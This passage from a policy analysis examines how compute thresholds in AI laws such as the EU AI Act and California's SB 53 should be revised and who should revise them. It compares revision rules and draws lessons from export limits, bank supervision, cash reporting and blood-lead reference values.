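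Their other sample clause tells the regulator to exclude models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no material risk. This guards against a law that covers too much but not one that covers too little, because the only check on an exclusion is the regulator's own confidence. In Europe, the governments pressing for change have mostly wanted a looser rule, so the greater need there is for a safeguard against covering too little.

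The remaining objection, and the one that deserves the most weight, is that state agencies may lack the staff and knowledge to set a threshold well. Arnold and Bernardo reply that legislators should choose a competent updater and give it money, data and access to experts. This is true, but it answers the objection only if the statute itself provides the funds and the experts. California's did not. It gave the task to a department with no evident experience of frontier AI, which gathers outside views through an online form. New York did better on money, since it charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the law, so the office does not depend on the yearly state budget alone. On expertise, the strongest answer would have been SB 1047's board.

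### When nobody uses the power

In the few cases so far, the bodies with power to revise a threshold have used it too little, whereas all three objections assume that an agency will overreach. The European Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold despite nearly two years of requests to review it. The US Commerce Department had 15 months to replace the placeholder threshold in Executive Order 14110 and did not finish.

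Agencies have reasons to delay revising a threshold. Any new threshold will disadvantage someone who can sue, and a paper from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that agencies will regulate more cautiously now that courts no longer defer to them. An old threshold also disadvantages people, but they have no new decision to challenge. Estimates of efficiency also differ so widely that an official can always ask for another study.

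A law's design can make delay easier. SB 1047 set a yearly deadline for the agency but kept the old thresholds in force if it missed the first one. Without that fallback, the duties might have lapsed and companies would have gained from every delay. The fallback removed that risk, but it also meant that a late update had no consequences for the agency or the companies. SB 53 sets a deadline for the department but none for the legislature. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, in the state's California Agency Reports list, already shows due dates up to 2039, and the legislature could ignore all 13 reports without breaking the law.

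Who benefits from leaving a threshold unchanged depends on what the law targets. California's law is meant to cover the frontier, so an unchanged threshold of 10^26 makes it stricter than intended. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above that line will more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Companies would then have good reason to demand a revision, and the legislature would probably hear from them. If a law instead targets a fixed level of capability, an unchanged threshold lets increasingly capable models through, and the people exposed to them don't know it. The power to revise is most likely to go unused where the threshold needs to be lowered, so a deadline matters more there.

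### Matching the holder to the decision

Who should revise a threshold depends on whether the legislature has decided what the threshold is for. If it has, keeping the number in line with that purpose is mainly a matter of measurement, and an agency with an express power to revise, its own funding and a deadline is best placed to do it. If it has not, each revision involves deciding whether to protect the public from last year's models, and elected members should make that decision themselves, on an agency's published advice.

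California should have let an agency calculate its threshold, since SB 53 clearly states what the threshold is meant to target. Instead, every change needs a new statute. The EU lets its Commission revise a threshold whose target is still in dispute. A decree is useful mainly for setting a first number in an emergency, and an international body is useful only once countries have agreed on a common limit.

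| Who decides | Example | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | SB 1047's $100 million cost floor | Usually slow, but sudden at the end of a session | Low | High: elected members vote in public | High, and concentrated in the final amendments |
| Agency advises, legislature decides | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Slow: about 19 months from evidence to effect in California | Depends on the agency chosen | High, though the legislature may ignore the advice | High at the vote, but a published report makes it easier to see |
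| Agency makes rules | SB 1047's two compute thresholds | Six months to over four years for US federal agencies, faster if the statute allows | Potentially the highest | Indirect, through appointments and courts | Moderate: fewer outsiders follow the process |
| Head of government | Executive Order 14110; South Korea's decree | Fast to make and, for an order without a statute, fast to undo | Depends on advisers | Direct but diluted among many issues | High: one office to persuade |
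| International body | The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals | Months if no state objects, longer if one does | Potentially high | Weak for voters, strong for governments | Works through governments that protect their own companies |

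## Writing the revision rule

After choosing who may change a threshold, a legislature still has to decide when they may change it, by how much and on what evidence. Heim and Koessler describe two approaches. The law can set a fixed value and tell a regulator to update it, as the EU and the 2023 American executive order did, or it can set a value that moves by rule, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator adjust the second kind too, because a formula cannot account for later findings about which models are dangerous.

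A drafter can also give the fixed value an end date, schedule reviews, cap the size of each change, or allow changes in only one direction.

### A figure that expires

The simplest rule is a number with an end date, such as "10^25 FLOP until 31 December 2027". It takes almost no work to administer, companies know which threshold applies until that day, and legislators have to reconsider the number when it expires.

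The right term depends on how large an error the legislature will accept. If it accepts a threshold that is wrong by a factor of k, and the correct value changes by a factor of r each year, the term in years is:

t = ln k / ln r

Suppose the legislature accepts a threefold error. If the law targets a fixed capability and efficiency improves threefold a year, the term is 12 months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the term is less than six months. If the law targets the frontier, and the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, the term is eight to ten months. A legislature that accepts a tenfold error can roughly double these terms.

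Most legislatures could not rewrite a statute that often, so the drafter must also decide what happens if the number expires without a replacement. If the duties lapse, companies gain from delay, and if the old number stays in force, as it would have under SB 1047, the end date has no effect. A better fallback is a number disliked by those most likely to oppose a decision. In the EU, a fallback of 3 × 10^24 would give France and Germany a reason to want a decision on time. The legislature must still find the fallback acceptable, since it may become law if no decision is made in time.

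The United States briefly had figures of this kind for AI chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, capped the computing capacity that an approved foreign data-centre company could install in any one country. The cap rose eightfold in published steps, from 633 million units of processing performance at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The Bureau meant the steps to keep these companies about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It set no figures beyond 2027 and planned to review the caps every year after that with three other departments.

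A published series of steps gives companies more certainty than any other rule for changing a threshold. But it commits the regulator to a three-year forecast, and the series does not adjust if that forecast is wrong.

### Reviews on a calendar

Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could review a threshold. The regulator first decides how many of the leading models to cover, then sets a threshold that will still cover about that many at the end of the review period. With a review every six months and training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold has to allow for compute doubling between reviews.

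Training runs typically take two to six months, so a review could change a company's duties partway through a run. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators publish forward-looking guidance, such as a non-binding range for the next thresholds. Companies could plan around the range, and the regulator could still depart from it after a breakthrough.

Their framework also lists evidence that should prompt a change. If evaluations keep finding that the covered models pose minimal risk, the threshold is probably too low and should rise. If evaluations find significant risks, the regulator must document them rigorously, including by monitoring models after release. The framework doesn't include such findings as a reason to lower the threshold, and it treats lowering the threshold as a last resort.

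These triggers favour raising the threshold. Evaluations of covered models can show that the threshold is too low, but they can't show that it is too high, because the evidence for that would come from models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. A drafter could correct this by requiring the regulator to test a sample of models just below the threshold before each review.

Erben and colleagues compare three ways of adjusting a threshold: a formula, reviews at fixed intervals, and ongoing assessment by an expert body. Fixed intervals leave time to consult industry and technical experts, but developers can time their projects around the dates, and the field may change too fast for the review schedule. Ongoing assessment is quicker and lets a permanent staff build up expertise, but it requires a capable institution, and companies may face new duties without warning. Erben and colleagues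 tentatively prefer ongoing assessment, and suggest that any of the three could include an emergency procedure for breakthroughs and a minimum period between changes.

The EU's experience counts against ongoing assessment without a deadline. Article 51(3) already requires the Commission to act "when necessary", which amounts to ongoing assessment, and the Commission has never changed the 10^25 threshold. A schedule would at least show the public when the Commission had missed a review. The drafter can make reviews harder to miss by requiring the regulator to publish a reasoned decision each time, even when it changes nothing. Otherwise, the public cannot tell whether the regulator chose to keep the threshold or failed to review it.

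Heim and Koessler propose reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months. The EU could review it that often but couldn't change it that often, because each change is subject to an objection period of three to six months. If reviews took place every six months, one could begin before the previous change had taken effect. The Commission would do better to monitor the threshold continuously and change it once a year.

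### A number that moves by formula

A threshold set by formula moves even if the regulator misses a review. The usual proposal is to set it at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. This suits a rule aimed at frontier models, and because it follows what developers build, the threshold doesn't rise in a year when runs stop growing.

The weakness is that the regulator would depend on the data companies give it. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information selectively to influence the threshold.

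Suppose the threshold is a fifth of the largest known run, and a laboratory has trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a smaller one with 8 × 10^25. If it reports the larger run, the threshold becomes 10^26 and its smaller model is exempt. If it keeps that run secret, and the largest run the regulator knows of is a rival's 2 × 10^26, the threshold is 4 × 10^25, which covers the smaller model and any competitors' models between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26. Reporting the best model honestly cannot exempt it, since a run is always larger than a fifth of itself, but the laboratory's decision whether to report can change which other models are covered.

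Checking companies' compute reports would catch only large lies. A regulator can add a third estimate, based on energy use, to the two standard ones, which are based on hardware and on the model's design. Erben and colleagues note that the first two can differ by a factor of two even when a company reports honestly, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A company that falsified all its figures consistently could still pass, because a regulator would need access to the hardware to be certain. Records from cloud companies would help, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

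If a formula ties the threshold to the largest training run, a company that misreports that run's compute by a factor of two moves the threshold twofold for every company, whereas under a fixed threshold the error affects only its own duties. Using the median of the five largest runs would limit the damage, since no single company could move it far. The regulator could also recalculate the threshold only once a year, so that a surprise announcement doesn't immediately change anyone's duties.

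A formula meant to hold a threshold at a fixed level of capability would lower the compute figure as algorithmic efficiency improves, much as some laws adjust money limits for inflation. The formula would need an equivalent of the price index, and the nearest candidate is effective compute, the amount of compute that would have produced the same performance without the improvements in methods. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP performs as well as one that would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP with GPT-4's methods, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP relative to GPT-4. A threshold expressed in effective compute would not need updating for efficiency.

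Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use, or when in a model's development to apply it. Text-prediction error is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of dangerous abilities, while tests of ability are more relevant but easier to game. Nobody can calculate effective compute reliably before training, and outsiders may need trade secrets to check it. Heim and Koessler think it could one day become something like the "GDP per capita" of AI, but currently consider it useful mainly inside companies.

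A legislature could avoid the index by fixing the rate, for instance by dividing the threshold by three each year. Everyone would know the threshold years ahead. But if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years, and if efficiency only doubled each year, the threshold would be more than three times too low.

### The export rule that followed open models

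The January 2025 export rule contained a formula for adjusting its compute threshold. Besides limiting chips, the rule required a licence to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not control "open-weight" models, whose weights are published, and the formula exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

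The Bureau reasoned that anyone wanting to misuse AI could download the best open model and would have no reason to steal a weaker closed one. The exemption would therefore grow each time somebody published a stronger open model, without a government decision. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the scale as floating upwards with published models.

The Bureau described the exemption in two ways that do not always give the same result. Its summary exempts closed models that are less powerful than the best open model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* follows that version and reports that these models are exempt even above 10^26 operations. But the Bureau's account of the control entry exempts a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on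 an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

Suppose a rule requires a licence for any model that exceeds the best open model. That model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it with typical methods still takes that many. One company uses better methods and trains a stronger model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Another uses compute inefficiently and trains a weaker model with 4 × 10^26. If the rule compares operations, the weaker model needs a licence and the stronger one is exempt. If it compares capability, only the stronger model needs a licence.

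The amount "needed" also falls as methods improve, so the operations test could have tightened again after a period without new open models. But its threshold could never have gone below 10^26 operations, because the law did not control anything smaller. The exemption could not have shrunk under the power test, since nobody can recall published weights.

In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the operations test exempted nothing that the rule would otherwise have controlled. But if a developer anywhere in the world had published a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to match, every closed model on Epoch AI's list would have been exempt from the export controls, including Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore have ended controls on American models by publishing a model of its own.

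Exporters could decide for themselves whether a model was exempt, relying on the Bureau's published guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask the Bureau to classify it. Exporters therefore had an incentive to make their models look weak on the benchmarks. They also had a commercial incentive to score well, since customers like high scores, but a company could have tested a model under less favourable conditions for the regulator than for its advertising.

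The rule also let developers train open models further and keep the resulting models exempt if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (National Law Review gives the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25.) The percentage let this limit grow with the models, while the fixed figure set a minimum.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before most exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so the exemption never had a real test. Its logic suited an export control, which aims to keep something from people who don't already have it, but would suit a domestic safety law much less well. If a company publishes a model that can help an amateur make a weapon, the danger to the public rises, yet a law with this formula would free other companies from their duties. A weaker closed model may add little to the risk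 of misuse at that point, but its provider should still have to report serious accidents.

### Four rules over the same three years

Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when the largest training run used 5 × 10^25, and that runs then grew fourfold a year while efficiency improved threefold a year. The table shows the threshold in force each December under four rules. The review happens every two years and resets the threshold to a fifth of the largest run. The last column uses Kumar and Manning's forecast for the first two rows and Epoch AI's counts for the last row.

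| Rule | Dec 2023 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Models covered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | About 77 |
| Review every two years | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Fewer than 24 |
| A fifth of the largest run | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 | Fewer still |
| Divided by three each year | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Hundreds |

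A company that trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP every year would have duties every year under the fixed rule and the efficiency rule. Under the fraction rule, its models would be exempt from 2024 onward. Under the two-year review, its November 2025 model would carry duties, but its January 2026 model would not. Only the efficiency rule would cover an imitator that trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026.

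The fraction rule looks neat in the table because the table is based on steady growth. If growth stalled after Grok-3, the formula would hold the threshold at about 9 × 10^25, while a reviewer who relied on the published growth rate would keep raising it and so exempt models still close to the frontier.

The efficiency rule meets a fixed-capability target, but it would overwhelm the regulator with older and smaller models. If the law exempted older models by date, companies could keep improving an exempt model, so the exemption would have to end after substantial further training.

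A low threshold is more workable if it carries light duties. Developers training models above 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP could register and answer a short questionnaire, and only those above 10^25 FLOP, or whose answers raised concerns, would have to do full evaluations. The drafter would then have two numbers to keep up to date, but a mistake in the lower one would burden companies less.

### Limits on the size and direction of a change

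A regulator with discretion can respond to things no formula measures, such as a surprising test result, but it may also use that discretion to loosen the law. Article 51(3) sets no numerical limit on changes to the threshold, so the Commission could multiply it by ten in a single delegated act. The legislature can reduce this risk by limiting the size of each change.

A cap on the size of each revision is useful only if the law also sets a minimum interval between revisions. A regulator allowed to triple the threshold at each revision could raise it ninefold in two revisions, so the law should cap the change over a period, for instance at threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would reach 2.7 × 10^26 after three years. A pure frontier target would by then be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27, or two to five times higher. That gap is a modest drawback of a rule that keeps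 a regulator from abandoning the original threshold in one step. The cap still allows a 27-fold rise over three years, however, so the legislature may also want to limit the total change from the original number.

The same cap is more dangerous when the threshold needs to fall. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the regulator may lower the threshold only threefold a year, a threshold meant to track a fixed capability will be 37 times too high after three years. Breakthroughs also tend to arrive suddenly, so a cap would hold the regulator back when it most needed to act. The limits should be looser for lowering the threshold than for raising it, or the emergency procedure suggested by Erben and colleagues should apply only to tightening.

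Increases to a cap can also be conditional. The January 2025 export rule limited most countries outside a group of close allies to a fixed total of chips for 2025 to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security could raise that total by up to 100%, but only for a government that had given security assurances. Similarly, a law could let the regulator raise a compute threshold only after testing models between the old and new thresholds and publishing the results.

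The strictest limit is a one-way rule that lets the regulator tighten the threshold but allows only the legislature to loosen it. In the EU, the Commission could then lower the threshold to 10^24 on its own, but raising it to 10^26 would require a vote by Parliament and the Council. Lobbying the regulator for a higher threshold would be pointless, and the legislature would have to loosen the law openly.

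A one-way rule, which lets the regulator lower the threshold but not raise it, suits a fixed-capability target because the correct number falls as methods improve. It suits a frontier target poorly because the number has to rise regularly, and the legislature would again have to make each increase. Heim and Koessler also expect precautionary thresholds to rise with better knowledge, which is another argument against a one-way rule. If tests showed that models just above 10^25 were harmless, the regulator would still have to keep them on the list.

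A rule that lets the regulator lower the threshold but not raise it may also discourage tightening. An official who lowers the threshold to 10^24 and then finds that it covers 300 harmless models cannot undo the mistake, so a cautious official may never lower it. The drafter can fix this by letting the regulator raise the threshold again, but not above the legislature's original figure.

### Duties that do not depend on the number

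Every rule so far depends on training compute remaining a fair guide to ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators could rely on this while developers made progress mainly through larger pre-training runs, because regulators could track the chips and roughly predict a new model's abilities. Erben and colleagues saw no sign at the time of writing that developers were turning instead to cheap further training of old base models. GPT-5 came out later and used a smaller training run, which makes it harder to share their confidence.

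Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing the trigger on companies instead of models. The duties would apply, for example, to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on compute. They point to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

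Updating a compute threshold may not be enough to keep it useful. A regulator can raise the number often enough to exclude old models, but no number will separate capable models from others if capability comes increasingly from sources other than training compute. The definition of training compute will also get harder to apply. It is unclear whether all the compute used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release, or whether a successor below the threshold should be covered if a covered model designed it to be more efficient. States may answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another, even if both use the same threshold.

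A company-based trigger avoids most of these questions and can reach risks that no single model creates. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention protecting secret training methods and monitoring insiders who might sabotage safety systems. They count five to ten frontier firms in the United States, spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on their systems. Coverage would also change less often than under a model-based trigger, because a company doesn't move in and out of the covered group with each release.

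A spending threshold also needs a revision rule, because more companies will pass any fixed amount as the industry grows. Accountants would have to decide which research counts as AI research, and a carmaker working on self-driving software might pass the threshold without building a general-purpose model. A developer could split its work among several companies to stay under the threshold unless the law counted affiliates together. These problems are more familiar than measuring compute, since tax and financial law already deal with similar ones, but the law would still have to address them.

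The effect of a company test depends on how the drafter combines it with the compute threshold. If a law requires both, as California, New York and Illinois do for their heaviest duties, the company test can only reduce the number of companies covered, and the law depends on the compute figure as much as before. If either test is enough, a leading company keeps its duties even when its best model falls below the threshold, so an outdated compute figure does less harm. Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose because a well-funded laboratory may train dangerous models before it sells anything.

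A similar "either" clause could use the number of users, which Heim and Koessler suggest combining with compute to catch the most widely used models. The clause would add nothing before a model is released.

None of these tests would cover the imitator. If the price of compute falls 30% a year and efficiency triples each year, a model that costs $200 million to train would cost about $11 million two years later. A firm spending $11 million would be far below any spending threshold meant for the largest laboratories, and probably below the compute threshold too. A legislature that wants to cover such a firm must either let the compute threshold fall or have the regulator look for such models and designate them one by one.

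## Checking whether a revision lowers protection

A revision rule limits how far and how often a threshold can move, but someone still has to judge whether a change leaves the public less protected than the original law did. That judgment depends on what the reviewer compares the new threshold with. American officials have faced this problem for decades with export limits on fast computers, a size limit in bank supervision, a cash-reporting limit and a reference value for lead in children's blood.

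### How small rises add up

Baseline creep results from comparing each proposed threshold only with the one in force. Officials make this comparison because companies currently follow that threshold and legislators will ask what would change. Five successive increases of 60% would then raise the threshold more than tenfold, without anyone having to justify an increase of that size.

The reason for covering a model also changes over time. At first the law covers it because it might help someone make a weapon. At the review, the official asks whether the model is still "state of the art", which requires only an up-to-date list of competitors. Eventually the answer is no, whatever the model can do. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how lawmakers use an easily measured proxy for a purpose they can't measure, and technology then changes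 until the proxy no longer serves that purpose. A compute threshold already uses compute as a proxy for ability, and ability as a proxy for danger. If the threshold follows the frontier, a model's rank among its competitors replaces both.

The firms that gain from a higher threshold are better organised than the public that loses. Suppose the duties cost 30 companies €2 million a year each and prevent harm worth €120 million a year, twice their total cost. The benefit to each of 450 million Europeans is about 27 cents a year. Each company will pay a lawyer to argue for a higher threshold, but hardly anyone will write in to defend so small a benefit.

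Raising a threshold also reduces the evidence available at the next review. A provider whose model drops out of the class no longer has to test it or report serious incidents, so the regulator knows less about those models. The absence of reported incidents then looks like proof that the last rise was safe.

### A thousandfold rise in export limits

The American limit on supercomputer exports, set in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), determined which sales to countries such as China, India and Russia needed a licence. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised it nearly a thousandfold. Faster hardware explains only part of this increase, because if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a limit that kept pace with them would have risen about 40-fold in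 eight years.

Most of the revisions came in the last two years. According to GAO, the limit announced in August 2000 was 28,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000, and a year later President Bush announced a limit of 190,000. The limit rose almost sevenfold in 17 months.

Congress had tried to control such rises. A 1998 defence act required the president to justify each one by reporting on the computers between the current limit and the proposed one: whether foreign suppliers sold them, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. These are good questions, but they cover only the increase from the current limit, so even complete answers about the rise to 190,000 would have left out the more than 400-fold rise before it.

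The president's report did not fully answer them. It predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted the manufacturers and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. The prediction relied on the computer industry. The industry's lobby group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had prompted the rise with a letter. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. The department later said it had analysed the market but did not give GAO the analysis.

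The report also contained very little about what the newly released computers could do. The Defense Department's figures showed that machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of its military computing needs. A 2001 study by the agency that runs the American nuclear arsenal had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO they had based the threshold on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses.

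Loosening a limit can also reduce what the government knows. After an earlier revision relaxed export controls in 1996, the number of export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Manufacturers then had to screen their own customers and keep records of them, and the information they sent to the government was incomplete.

The government had a serious argument for raising the limit. The State Department held that nobody could control computing power any longer, because buyers could link small computers into a powerful cluster. GAO replied that a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found clusters inferior to a single large machine. But GAO had reported in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective and that MTOPS was an outdated measure. The limit was therefore losing its effect even between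 revisions, so raising it may have given up less protection than a thousandfold increase suggests. The government never did the analysis that would show how much protection was lost.

Export controls exist to keep goods from a rival, so they fail once the rival can get equivalent goods elsewhere. They are a poor guide to AI safety law in this respect, because a company that tests its model and reports accidents protects people even if its competitors sell equally capable models.

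### A fivefold rise in bank supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required stricter standards for American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in one step. Congress also let the Federal Reserve, which supervises large banks, decide whether to apply the standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted rules that reduced the requirements for many of these banks. Silicon Valley Bank was in that range when it failed in March 2023.

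The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own part in the failure. It found that the bank's managers had handled its risks badly, that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and that when supervisors did find weaknesses, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. It also blamed the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision.

To measure the effect of the looser rules, the Federal Reserve calculated how the bank would have fared under the old ones. The old rules would have required it to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. It would have been about $8 billion short of that requirement in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. The Federal Reserve would have first stress-tested the bank in 2020 instead of 2024. The bank's main capital ratio would have been 10.4% instead of 12.1%, because the old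 rules counted losses on certain bonds that a bank had not yet sold.

The review concluded that tougher requirements might not have prevented Silicon Valley Bank's failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The bank might also have changed its business to avoid the old rules. The full 30-day rule applied to banks with less than $250 billion in assets only if they had at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank could have kept its exposure below that amount.

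So the 30-day rule did not depend on the $50 billion line. Regulators changed the rule in 2019, and according to bankregblog's *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, some of their changes went further than the 2018 act required. A critic who compared only $50 billion with $250 billion would have missed one of the changes that mattered most to this bank.

The European Commission would create a similar middle band if it raised the AI threshold to 10^26. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer face the presumption, but the Commission could still designate them one at a time. The Federal Reserve had comparable discretion over Silicon Valley Bank and chose light rules with long transition periods, so the bank had not yet had its first stress test when it failed. After the failure, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, said he planned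 to revisit the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets (Sagalow 2023).

Banks are easier to supervise than AI models because they report their assets in regular accounts, while outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute. A bank failure is also public, and investigators can work out which rules applied. If a revision exempted a model from testing duties and the model then helped someone plan an attack, perhaps nobody would ever connect the attack with the revision.

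### A cash limit that nobody changed

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a limit that the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. In 2023 prices the original limit would be about $72,880, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Inflation has therefore reduced the limit to about a seventh of its original value, making the law stricter without a vote to change it. If the limit had kept up with prices, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

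Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023. Over the same period, law-enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of the reports in the government's main search system. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) had already found that the volume of reports made analysis difficult, expensive and slow. Unopened reports aren't necessarily wasted, since investigators can't know in advance which customers will matter, but very few of them ever contribute to a case.

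A Senate bill of October 2025 would raise the limit to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation, according to Benesch's *The “Streamline Act” Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds*. This would triple the current limit, but $30,000 is less than half the original 1972 limit in real terms, so the law would still be stricter than it was then. A reviewer who compared the new limit only with the current one would miss this and oppose the increase for the wrong reason.

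The limit has stayed the same mainly because nobody had to decide whether to change it. Congress told the Treasury to report by January 2022 on whether to adjust it. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that members of both parties were still pressing for a rise in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still considering one in September.

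The Treasury has meanwhile lowered the limit where it sees the greatest risk. In certain areas of Texas and New Mexico, currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. Each order lasts at most 180 days, so the Treasury must then decide whether it is still needed. An AI regulator could similarly combine a higher general threshold with temporary lower ones, for example for models trained on biological data.

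Correcting a cash limit is much easier than correcting a compute threshold. A price index shows what $10,000 in 1972 is worth today, but there is no such index for algorithmic efficiency. Inflation also only makes a cash limit stricter, while an unchanged compute threshold can become stricter or looser over time.

### A reference value for lead that follows the population

Until 2012, American health officials identified children with lead poisoning by a fixed level of 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Fewer than 1% of children aged one to five reached it, according to *Increased Incidence and Altered Risk Demographics of Childhood Lead Poisoning*. In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) switched to a relative measure, the level that 97.5% of young children are below. This was 5 micrograms at first, and CDC lowered it to 3.5 in 2021, after exposure had fallen.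 Wheeler and Brown (2013) estimated in *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years* that 535,000 children were at or above 5 micrograms in 2007–2010.

Scientists know of no safe blood lead level, according to *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, CDC's account of the 2021 change, so the value does not separate safe levels from dangerous ones. By design, about 2.5% of young children will exceed it, however little lead they have in their blood. Germany uses the level that 95% of its children are below, which is 1.9 micrograms for girls aged three to ten, according to *Blood lead levels in children and soil lead contamination*, a study of a former German mining area. A four-year-old girl with 3 micrograms would therefore be above the German value and below the American one, though the risk to her brain would be the same in both countries.

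A frontier target for AI ranks models against each other, as the lead value ranks children. The lead value became stricter only because children's exposure fell. If exposure had risen, the same rule would have raised the value, and a child with 10 micrograms per deciliter could have dropped off the list even though the lead in her blood was as harmful as before. AI models become more capable every year, so a threshold that follows the leading ones stops covering older models even if they are as dangerous as before.

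Relative measures also need someone to update them. In its *Standard Surveillance Definitions and Classifications*, CDC committed to updating its blood lead reference value every four years, but the first update took nine. Some experts opposed a lower value. Paulson and Brown (2019), in *The CDC blood lead reference value for children*, argued that using 3.5 to guide treatment would put practitioners in an "untenable position", partly because the harm at such levels is lasting but subtle. Their objection suggests that a relative measure can identify unusually high cases without indicating how to respond to them.

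The lead case differs from AI in two main ways. Parents, doctors and health officials all want lead exposure to fall, whereas AI companies earn money by increasing capability. Doctors can also measure lead directly, and the harm it does to a child depends little on other people, but the harm from a model depends on who uses it and how well others can defend themselves. This is the best reason to think that a model might have become safer once newer models have overtaken it.

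### Five tests for a proposed change

The four cases suggest five tests for any change to a compute threshold. They are an original synthesis, and no AI law prescribes them.

1. Restate the new number at the original level of capability. The reviewer multiplies it by the efficiency gained since the law began, using a slow and a fast estimate, to find what the same capability would have taken at the start. The $30,000 cash proposal shows how much this can change the picture. If the law follows the frontier, the reviewer also checks whether the number has kept its original place among the models of the day.

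2. Add up every change since the start. The sum should include counting rules, exemptions and guidance as well as the number, because the loosening that mattered to Silicon Valley Bank was partly in companion rules.

3. List the models that the change would release, and what they can do. Congress asked for something like this in 1998, when it told the president to report on the computers between the old and new limits. For AI the list should include test results on weapons, hacking and autonomy, the number of users, and whether anyone can download the model.

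4. Name the new evidence and who produced it. A forecast from companies that would benefit counts for little until somebody independent has checked it, as the Itanium servers show. The number of models above the threshold is evidence only about workload.

5. Check that a way back exists, and estimate how long it takes. The reviewer should ask how many months would pass between the discovery that a released model is dangerous and the return of its duties.

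A revision can fail one of these tests and still be right. A threshold that follows the frontier will nearly always fail the first part of the first test, because it is meant to stop covering models that newer ones have overtaken. Its supporters should say openly that the law no longer covers abilities it once covered, and explain why that is acceptable.

### Applying the tests to a rise to 10^26

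Suppose the Commission proposes in December 2026 to raise the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, three years after negotiators settled on the original figure. The first test gives very different answers depending on what the threshold is meant to catch:

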